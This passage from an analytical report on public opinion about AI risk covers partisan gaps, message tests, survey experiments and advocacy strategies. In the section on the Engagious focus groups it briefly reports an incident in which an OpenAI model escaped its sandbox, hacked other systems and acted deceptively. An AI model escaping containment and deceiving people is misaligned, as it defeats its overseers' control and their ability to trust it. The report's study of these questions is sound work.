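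Confidence in government shows a clearer partisan effect. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of Republicans and about 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively in 2024. By February 2026, with Trump in the White House, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Supporters of each party evidently trust the government more when their own side runs it, and this would probably be true on any subject. Anderson and Bishop also found that more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than trusted the United States (36%), which is consistent with this pattern.

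Views of AI companies have also split by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to trust companies to develop AI responsibly in 2024, but differed by 12 points two years later. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in a survey of corporate reputations, and links it to the administration's support for AI development and deregulation. The timing fits that explanation, but the companies' closeness to Trump and Democrats' general dislike of both him and the companies would have the same effect.

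The table compares the parties on several questions from 2026. The confidence figures come from Gottfried and colleagues, and the rest come from Annenberg's summer survey.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Not confident in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Not confident in government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 |
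| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The partisan gap is smallest on the broadest question about AI and largest on questions that touch something the parties already disagree about, such as the environment or the government's record. Because the administration is now Republican, a question about its record partly measures opinion of Trump. A question about the principle of regulation can give a different result. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 58% wanted strict regulation of AI, and Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind".

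Polls conflict on whether data centres are becoming a partisan issue. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose more among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) than among Democrats (from 57% to 69%), so the gap narrowed slightly. But the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a survey in which the gap widened between January and July 2026. Opposition to a centre within three miles rose from 26% to 33% among Trump voters and from 33% to 53% among Harris voters. The surveys asked different questions and defined partisans differently, which may explain the conflict.

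Matt Levendusky, one of the researchers behind the Annenberg surveys, calls data centres "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue". In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, he says opposition is widespread both where people have organised against data centres and where they haven't. Local campaigns are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but national news could have reached people in both kinds of place.

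Trump's AI summit in autumn 2026 may have worked as a party cue, but the evidence is weak. Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and within weeks Navigator Research found that Republicans' net view of AI (the percentage favourable minus the percentage unfavourable) had risen from −1 to +15. But it had been +17 in December 2025, so the low September figure may have been the exception, perhaps because company leaders had just called for a slowdown or because the sample was unusual. With about 400 Republicans in each poll, the margin of error for a change in this net figure would be about 13 points before weighting, and weighting could raise it above the 16 points observed. Also, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the executive order that came with it.

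### A warning about sorting

Some researchers think party will matter much more. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected AI to help or harm, then used latent class analysis to divide the respondents into four types. A significant portion saw AI as a threat that would hurt consumers and replace workers, and they preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already polarise voters along party lines.

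This is compatible with Pew's finding of equal concern. A Republican and a Democrat can be equally uneasy about AI in daily life but disagree about who will lose from it and whether government should protect those people's jobs. However, the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether polarisation is growing or what caused it. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders. But they could just as well be applying their existing opinions about companies and workers to a new subject.

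Politicians may be polarizing on AI sooner than voters. *How new issues become polarized* finds that American state legislators often cooperated on AI at first, partly because it was unclear which party owned the issue. Cooperation became harder as AI was tied to issues that one party already claimed, lobbying grew more coordinated, and proposals became stricter. If legislators start to vote along party lines, their supporters will have clearer cues to follow.

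For now, many Americans trust neither party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. Navigator Research found that 44% trusted neither or were unsure on AI, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

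Polls that offer only the two parties as answers suggest more partisanship. Fox News reported in April 2026 that 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans. Among those who chose a party in the AP-NORC poll, 52% chose the Democrats, which is nearly the same result. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September, so the balance may have shifted or depend on the pollster.

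Naming party leaders divides people much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on regulating AI. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas tested. Many people who are unsure which party is better on AI evidently still prefer one of these two politicians.

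Cues from leaders probably won't reach everyone equally. Pew's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) used cluster analysis to sort 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about political and social values, without using their party affiliation. The four most ideological and politically engaged groups make up 38% of the public, and the rest have more mixed values or follow politics less closely. About 15% of Republicans have values that put them in a group left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats are in a group right of centre.

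Pew's nine groups may partly be slices of continuous scales, like the segments of opinion on AI, but they still show how differently Republicans might respond to the president. Trump's approval is 90% among the No Apologies Right and 36% among the Pragmatic and Polite Right, more than half of whom are Republican or lean Republican. A cue from Trump should move the first group much more than the second. If both groups moved by the same amount after a Trump speech, something other than loyalty to him would probably be responsible.

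### How to tell if party takes over

Party affiliation could come to link people's views on different AI questions, as it does on many other issues. People would then favour a pause and oppose a data centre because their party took both positions, even if they saw no other connection between the two.

The party gaps are currently much too small for party alone to produce a strong correlation between people's answers about AI. If the two parties are equally large and opinion as a whole is about evenly divided, the correlation that party alone would create between two answers is roughly the product of their party gaps. For AI's effects on jobs and on the environment, that is 0.16 × 0.21, or about 0.03. The average correlation between Bullock and colleagues' questions about harm is 0.65. Party alone could produce that only if the gap on each question were about 81 points (0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65).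 Americans do sometimes divide almost that deeply, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on whether Harris or Trump would have done better on immigration, inflation and the economy. But this calculation covers the public as a whole, and party may already matter more among the most engaged partisans.

If this changed, the party gap would widen even on questions with no obvious link to older disputes, such as whether AI could escape human control. Among people of the same party, opinions on one AI question would also become less predictive of opinions on another, because most of the correlation between them would come from differences between the parties.

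Pew may be able to make a sharper comparison with its nine groups because it draws its respondents from one standing panel. About a quarter of the large group it calls Order and Opportunity Left are Republicans or lean Republican. These Republicans should answer questions about AI much like the Democrats in the same group if values structure opinions on AI, and like other Republicans if party does.

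To find out whether people adopt their party's position on AI or switch to a party that shares their own, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a party takes a clear position. If people follow party cues, the party's supporters would move towards its position, and independents would move less. If the issue instead changes party loyalties, people's opinions on AI would stay the same and some of them would switch parties. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Magistro that could provide some of this evidence, with four survey waves of 2,000 people over 18 months. Its usefulness here will depend on how many people take part more than once.

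## Whether different groups need different messages

Party explains little of how Americans differ over AI, but other divisions could still matter for persuasion. If opinion runs along a single scale from relaxed to worried, the message that works best on worried people should also work best on relaxed people, even if it moves one group further. If people instead hold packages of views, the best message for one segment should often be a poor choice for another. If most survey answers are loosely held, many messages should change them, but not for long.

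An experiment can distinguish between the first two predictions. Suppose researchers divide the residents of two imaginary towns, Ashton and Burton, into two groups of equal size and measure how many percentage points each message adds to the share of people willing to sign a petition.

| Town | Group 1: jobs / extinction | Group 2: jobs / extinction | Gain from the best single message | Gain from the best message for each group |
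|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | 9 / 6 | 4 / 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Burton | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 5 | 9 |

In Ashton, the message about jobs works best in both groups, so a second message adds nothing. In Burton, tailoring adds 4 points. But tailoring isn't always worthwhile when groups respond best to different messages. If the jobs message added 6 points and the extinction message 5 in one group, and the reverse were true in the other, tailoring would add only half a point. A campaign that sent half its messages to the wrong group would lose that gain.

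### The test of 18 messages

The best-known message test on AI risk comes from the Seismic Foundation, the group that made the segments of worried, active citizens. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

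The simplest way to score such a best-worst test is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as "least compelling" from the number of times they picked it as "most compelling", then divide by the number of times people saw it. For example, if ten people each see the same four messages once, you divide each message's difference by ten.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
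|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 2 | 5 | −0.3 |

Analysts often estimate a strength *u* for each message instead. The probability that someone picks message *j* as the most compelling of the four on the screen is then

e^*u*ⱼ / (e^*u*₁ + e^*u*₂ + e^*u*₃ + e^*u*₄)

The method's main advantage is that people can't call everything important. In the real test, each person saw each theme about ten times, which gives a fairly detailed picture of their preferences.

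Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the exact wording seems to have mattered least for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero.

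This looks more like Ashton than Burton, though some groups differed. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and women responded more than men to messages about children. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. This could mean that they liked the theme more than other age groups did, or that it was their favourite theme, which would contradict the paper's claim that jobs and children did best in every demographic group. The sample of 1,063 probably included fewer than 200 people in this age group, so themes with similar scores could easily change rank by chance.

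### What the ranking leaves out

A best-worst test can't measure how strong the messages are in absolute terms. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some messages must score below average even if all of them are moving. Adding the same amount to every *u* in the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the messages can therefore give the same answers as someone who would never sign one.

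The score also penalises messages that divide people. In the invented example, extinction ranks below weapons even though twice as many people found extinction the most compelling. A campaigner who wants a few intense supporters might care more about the first column than the score.

Another survey from the same month shows how much the format matters. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 American adults to judge reasons against building superhuman AI one at a time. Of these, 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason, the same share as for AI becoming impossible to control and slightly more than for four other risks. Mass unemployment was considered a good reason not to build AI at the level of human experts by 61%. The two surveys are compatible, because people can accept extinction as a good reason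 to stop and still find jobs a better reason to write to a legislator. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to consider extinction a good reason, with 79% of those who knew most agreeing, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said would motivate them, but their own focus groups are a reason to treat those answers with caution. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that scored highest in the test may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting signatures.

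The Seismic Foundation campaigns on AI risk, and its paper, by Trippenbach and colleagues, argues for starting with everyday harms. That is no reason to dismiss the ranking, since a group worried about catastrophe had little to gain from finding that messages about it ranked low. But Seismic wrote all the messages, and three per theme is a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low rank of existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience with such a danger. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

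### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics also argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. If so, a campaign that used both themes would undermine itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

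In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, by 0.18. In the third experiment, the effects were 0.25 and 0.12, although the second was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Roughly half to two-thirds of the added worry seems to have carried over to immediate harms, as one would expect if people have a general level of concern about AI.

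The second experiment produced the only result that supports the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which had more participants, showed a difference of 0.11 in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so an isolated result like this deserves little weight.

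The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other AI risks "simply is not true". That is fair for individual readers of headlines, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether such talk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It could, because a legislature has limited time even if its voters can worry about two things at once.

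### Experiments that measured support or action

Randomised experiments can measure a message's effect without asking people how compelling they found it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run in October and early November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

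In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country, so the experiment doesn't support writing separate messages for the left and the right.

The effect of each statement depended on people's earlier beliefs. The pessimistic statement increased talk of job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. This is compatible with a single scale, because people who already agree with a message have little room to move towards it.

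The results for action were less encouraging. Participants could choose to support one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on their willingness to sign one, and the other two statements lowered it by 3 to 3.5 points. About 43% said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did, roughly one signature for every 14 people who said they would sign. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced signatures, but stated motivation is still a poor guide to how many people will act. The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later. Reading one statement once may be too little to have a lasting effect, especially as Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys.

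*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a British trial from March 2026, in which the non-profit Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction was the least mobilising harm, scoring 14 out of 100. This supports the American ranking with a better design, though the trial still measured what people said they would do. Social Change Lab also has a stake in the subject, since its appeal for funding, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, argues that advocates need evidence on which strategies work.

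American voters seem to agree across party lines about protecting children from AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and told each of them about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Holding AI companies liable for harm to children made candidates more attractive to both Trump and Harris voters. Reactions were less uniform when the candidate wanted to limit state AI laws or speed up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about both, but those in the six states the survey covered in depth were more hostile.

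The publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, and Toscano and Stone themselves advise caution about what people say would change their vote. The institute's later survey, *By 20 to 1 Americans want the White House to safety test*, also found that both camps strongly support testing AI to keep children and families safe.

The largest set of experiments, the Blue Rose Research tests, has a partisan purpose. The tests covered more than 1,000 short videos from January 2025 to March 2026, and populist videos about AI helped Democrats more than videos on other topics. One video warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, free healthcare, protected housing and higher taxes on billionaires. Viewers may have liked the promises whatever they thought of AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology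 think tank ITIF, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis and calls the exercise "optimizing disinformation". Even if the figure were accurate, the videos would be weak evidence about AI messages because the tests measured support for a party, not for any AI policy.

Evidence from other issues gives campaigners another reason to doubt that tailoring messages is worth the effort. Argyle (2025) reports two experiments in which GPT-4 tried to change Americans' positions on immigration and schools. Some participants received arguments tailored to their traits and beliefs. All the approaches changed opinions, but the tailored messages did no better than a single basic argument (Petrova 2026, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*). Tailoring might work better for messages about AI, but campaigners who want to use it should have to show that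 it does.

### One sequence for conservatives and liberals

Tailoring could also mean keeping the same story and changing the evidence or the proposed remedy. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the best illustration. It reports on focus groups held in the summer of 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people continuously adjust a rating while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences raise or lower the ratings.

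The firm held the first round on 28 and 29 July. Participants supported six proposed policies, including government tests and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The case for worrying about catastrophe did less well. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies.

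The second round took place on 13 and 20 August, after the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known. In Engagious' account, an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. The new script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the incident, moved on to possible catastrophes and finished with the six policies. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies.

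Conservatives and liberals still differed, mainly over the remedy. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and they worried more about China obtaining advanced chips. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. A campaigner could answer these objections separately without changing the main message. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested* cites climate research in which "standards" worked better than alternative words across the political spectrum, so the best wording may not need to differ either.

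The focus groups are much weaker evidence than the randomised experiments. Engagious doesn't say in its summary how many people took part or who paid for the research, and participants in a focus group can influence each other. The firm also changed other things between rounds, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, so the incident alone may not explain the improvement. No group heard the catastrophe first, so the results can't show that the order matters.

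Two larger surveys had results similar to those of the focus groups. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, from June 2026, support for government oversight varied from 59% to 78% depending on the question's framing. But the parties differed by only five points on whether the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed).

In Britain, Diffusion used dial tests on five policy messages in a survey of 2,774 adults. According to its *UK Compass*, the best messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Diffusion also found that restraining the power of technology billionaires was the only framing tested that appealed both to supporters of the left-wing Greens and to a majority of voters for the right-wing Reform UK. Diffusion's six segments varied in how strongly they responded, but the two most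 likely to change their vote preferred the same message structure as everyone else.

On balance, the evidence favours one main message over a separate one for each segment. Messages about jobs and children do well with almost every group, and randomised experiments have found little difference between how the left and right respond. The case for tailoring is stronger for details such as whose warning to quote and which policy to propose. The overall case for tailoring could also strengthen if researchers tested messages on segments like Diffusion's Hopeful Regulators and Market Optimists, who differ mainly over government. Comparisons by age or party might miss such differences.

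### Whether extinction still comes last

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues is more than a year old, and existential risk may have scored low partly because the danger seemed hypothetical in October 2025. The British result from March 2026 suggests that little had changed by then, at least in Britain. The Engagious groups suggest that a real incident made the danger seem more plausible in August, especially to conservatives. In the autumn, most American adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, but it is much easier for a message about survival to raise concern than to outperform messages about jobs and children.

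Information about AI can measurably change public opinion, though a single news story may not change it permanently. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some of whom had an algorithm as their boss. Working for an algorithm had little influence on their views about using AI in government decisions, while factual information shifted those views significantly. Most people will never encounter an AI that has escaped its developers, so how they learn about such incidents may matter a good deal.

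Some audiences are already receptive to warnings of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI was 70%. People who choose to attend such a talk are very unusual, and without a comparison group the survey can't show how much the talk persuaded them. But an average score for the whole public conceals minorities like this one.

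Extinction has probably become more believable since the 2025 test, but it probably still motivates fewer people than jobs or children do. The evidence from after the summer of 2026 doesn't directly compare the three. Researchers could settle this by repeating the 18 messages and first giving a random half of the sample a short account of the Hugging Face incident. If the extinction message did better than in 2025 only in that half, campaigners would need to describe the incident themselves; if it did better in both, the news would already have had that effect. The researchers should also offer a real petition, since few people who promise to sign one do.

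## What each reading implies for strategy

A campaigner who knows which message works still has to decide whether to recruit the public at all and, if so, what to do with the people the message attracts. People who want governments to guard against an AI catastrophe have argued about these choices mainly in essays and online discussions, and at least five strategies have supporters. Each depends on assumptions about public opinion, usually American opinion.

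### Starting with harms people already feel

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise people over jobs, children and relationships, then steer the pressure towards laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. When several constituencies complain about AI for different reasons, legislators have an incentive to act, and the laws they pass can cover more than the original complaints. Anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers. Once a law has established auditors to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm, it is easier to give them the further task of checking whether chatbots can help someone make a biological weapon. The precedent is environmental policy, which brought together issues as different as air quality, biodiversity and energy security.

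Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar case, with more emphasis on who takes part. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will inevitably deal with AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

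This strategy assumes that people who join over one harm will come to support rules against others. That is plausible if people differ mainly in how concerned they are about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines suggest that concern spreads between dangers, but it spread most clearly from catastrophe to everyday harms, and this strategy needs the opposite effect.

Critics reply that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints may drop the one its founders care about most. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects popular causes such as environmental worries and hostility to big companies to take over, because they are easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree, warning that a campaign about present harms could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without making governments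 better able to regulate. Transformer answers that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so campaigners may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. But those allies may not support the right laws.

The coalition of people worried about AI already shows signs of strain. One Transformer reader objects that unemployment is a general AI governance problem that has nothing to do with safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes concentrated power as common ground, even for people who fear it for different reasons. But people who share that fear may still disagree about a concrete proposal. If a halt to AI development caused a recession,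 for instance, those who had joined to protect their jobs might well turn against it.

### Four groups and three bills

A hypothetical public of four groups shows how such a coalition can split. All four agree that AI has gone too far and needs tighter rules. They vote on three separate bills: safety rules for chatbots that children use, a limit on new data centres, and a requirement that companies get a government licence before building frontier models, the most advanced ones.

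| Group | Share | Main complaint about AI | Child-safety rules | Data-centre limit | Frontier licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 35% | Chatbots may harm children | Yes | No (they want the tax revenue for schools) | Yes |
| Neighbours | 25% | Noise and electricity bills | No (they dislike age checks) | Yes | No (they distrust a new agency) |
| Workers | 20% | AI may take their jobs | Yes | Yes | No (they think licences protect big companies) |
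| Worriers | 20% | AI may escape human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | | | **75%** | **65%** | **55%** |

All three bills pass, each with a different coalition. Parents, Workers and Worriers pass the child-safety rules. Neighbours, Workers and Worriers pass the data-centre limit, and Parents and Worriers pass the licences. If a poll asked whether AI needs tighter rules, everyone would say yes, but the result wouldn't show which groups support which bill.

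Asking about each bill separately is of limited help because, as in the three invented towns, the totals don't show whether the same people support each bill. Here the three bills have 75%, 65% and 55% support. If people differed only in how concerned they were, 55% would support all three. If the answers were unrelated, 27% would (0.75 × 0.65 × 0.55). In this public, 20% do, because only the Worriers support every bill.

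The difference matters if legislators combine the bills. If people reject any package that contains something they dislike, the combined bill gets 20% support. But if Parents accept it to get the child-safety rules and Neighbours accept it to get the data-centre limit, it gets 80% even without the Workers. Legislators can't tell from support figures which result to expect, because the figures don't measure how much each group cares about each part.

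The order of the bills matters too. The Worriers might help pass the child-safety rules first and hope that the Parents support licences in return. But those rules would pass with 55% even if every Worrier voted against them, so the Parents would have little reason to reciprocate. If half the Parents then lost interest and didn't vote, the licences would get 37.5 of the remaining 82.5 votes, or 45%, and fail. The Worriers have more bargaining power over the data-centre limit, which would fail if they opposed it. They could demand support for licences in return for their votes, but they would have to bargain with the groups that dislike licences.

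American campaign groups may soon face this problem. Gage identifies six factions in the politics of AI that the usual labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", hide. Safety groups and populists could both spend money against the industry's candidates in 2026 without agreeing on any bill, but they will have to agree on some to pass laws in the new Congress.

### Saying plainly that AI could kill everyone

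Some campaigners think it is a mistake to approach extinction risk indirectly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges people who expect a catastrophe to say so, particularly if they work in policy. Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to respond seriously to someone who treats the threat as obvious and serious than to someone who seems ashamed of believing in it. This approach depends on people, especially officials, being more willing to hear about extinction than cautious campaigners believe.

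Soares tests this against California's SB 1047. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded from its failure that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares, who had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, concluded the reverse. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about regulation in terms of competition with China or protecting established companies, so the real reason for it evidently hadn't reached them. Soares also thinks a mild bill looks suspicious, because people who expect everybody to die would ask for more than annual reports. But Soares admits the bill's failure fits both explanations.

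The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is somewhat better evidence. They asked seven national security professionals for a comment, and five praised the book strongly while one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it in private. Readers who agree to endorse a book are also a poor guide to voters. The main objection to plain speaking as a way to mobilise the public is that, in message tests, messages about extinction motivate people less than messages about jobs or children.

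The objection is much weaker against speaking plainly with officials, which is what Soares mostly recommends. An official considering whether to let the government stop a company from training a model needs a reason that would justify that power. Electricity bills wouldn't justify it, and an official who hears only about them will probably propose something about electricity.

Another objection is that some listeners may conclude that violence is justified. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old in connection with a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The suspect had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something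 better to do. One attack can't settle whether warnings about AI lead to violence, but opponents can use it against everyone who gives them.

### Influencing policy without building a movement

That kind of guilt by association is one of Leicht's reasons for opposing any popular AI safety movement. Leicht assumes that the public already broadly supports regulation, and that this support is valuable because politicians believe it is genuine.

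Movements also tend to hold on to specific demands, while useful AI policies change quickly. Leicht thinks a movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would be almost unworkable now. Road safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits because the number of deaths shows what remains to be done, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk that way.

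The more original argument is that well-funded organising makes protests less credible as a sign of public opinion. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly, Leicht thinks, because the opposition looked spontaneous. A politician doesn't much care about 5,000 activists' votes but may see their protest as a sign of a wider mood. Suppose a legislator thinks local voters are equally likely to be angry about AI or indifferent to it. If protests happen 80% of the time where people are angry and 20% of the time where they are indifferent, a protest raises the probability of anger from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If a well-funded organisation raises those rates to 90% and 80%, a protest raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Genuine protesters lose influence too, because the legislator can't tell them apart from those the organisation mobilised.

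*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an openly partisan article in The Dossier, calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement that serves wealthy donors. The source of an organisation's money doesn't show that its supporters are insincere, but the accusation can do damage even if it is unfair.

Sherman objected in the comments that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about a threat to everyone's children, and asked for an example of a mass movement without the masses. Leicht replied that the essay was aimed at organisations that deliberately build a movement, not at members of the public who get involved on their own. Another commenter pointed out that the coalition behind Brexit has survived a change of demands, but doubted that this leads to good policy.

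Experts can't easily take the public's place, either. A reader of Leicht's newsletter recalls the American debate about banning nuclear tests, in which scientists with equal credentials contradicted each other and weakened the authority of both sides. A legislator who hears two eminent AI researchers disagree may simply ask what voters want.

Leicht instead proposes narrow organisations that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright or unions on jobs. The model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. This is closer to the broad coalition than the essay's title suggests, since in both cases people campaign about harms they already care about, but here nobody asks them to join an AI safety movement. In the invented public, each group would lobby for its own bill, which would avoid quarrels but leave the Worriers as the only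 people actively campaigning for licences.

### Using hostility as a brake

Another strategy is to rely on people's dislike of AI without trying to make them agree on anything, since two people can block the same project for unrelated reasons. Hostile public opinion makes it easier for employees to blow the whistle and for journalists to find an audience. It also encourages companies to make promises that critics can quote later, and gives mayors, state prosecutors and legislators a reason to obstruct AI projects.

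Data centres are the best example. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a count of 48 projects, worth over $150 billion, that were blocked or delayed in 2025. Voters in one Missouri city removed half their council over a $6 billion project. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. Merchant sees the November ballot measures as only the beginning.

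Obstruction works because a project usually needs several approvals. If five bodies each approve 80% of projects, and their decisions are independent, only 33% (0.8⁵) get through. But the same arithmetic applies to a licensing law, which needs the approval of committees, two houses and a president. Requiring many approvals favours the status quo, which helps people trying to block a new data centre but hinders those trying to license the training of frontier models, since companies can continue training in existing data centres without a licence until a law passes.

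The main worry about this strategy is that hostility will repel people who might otherwise accept the case for safety. Some people who want faster AI development say ill-informed attacks on the technology drove them to that view. Many people who are hostile to AI also believe that talk of powerful AI is a sales pitch, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that it may escape control.

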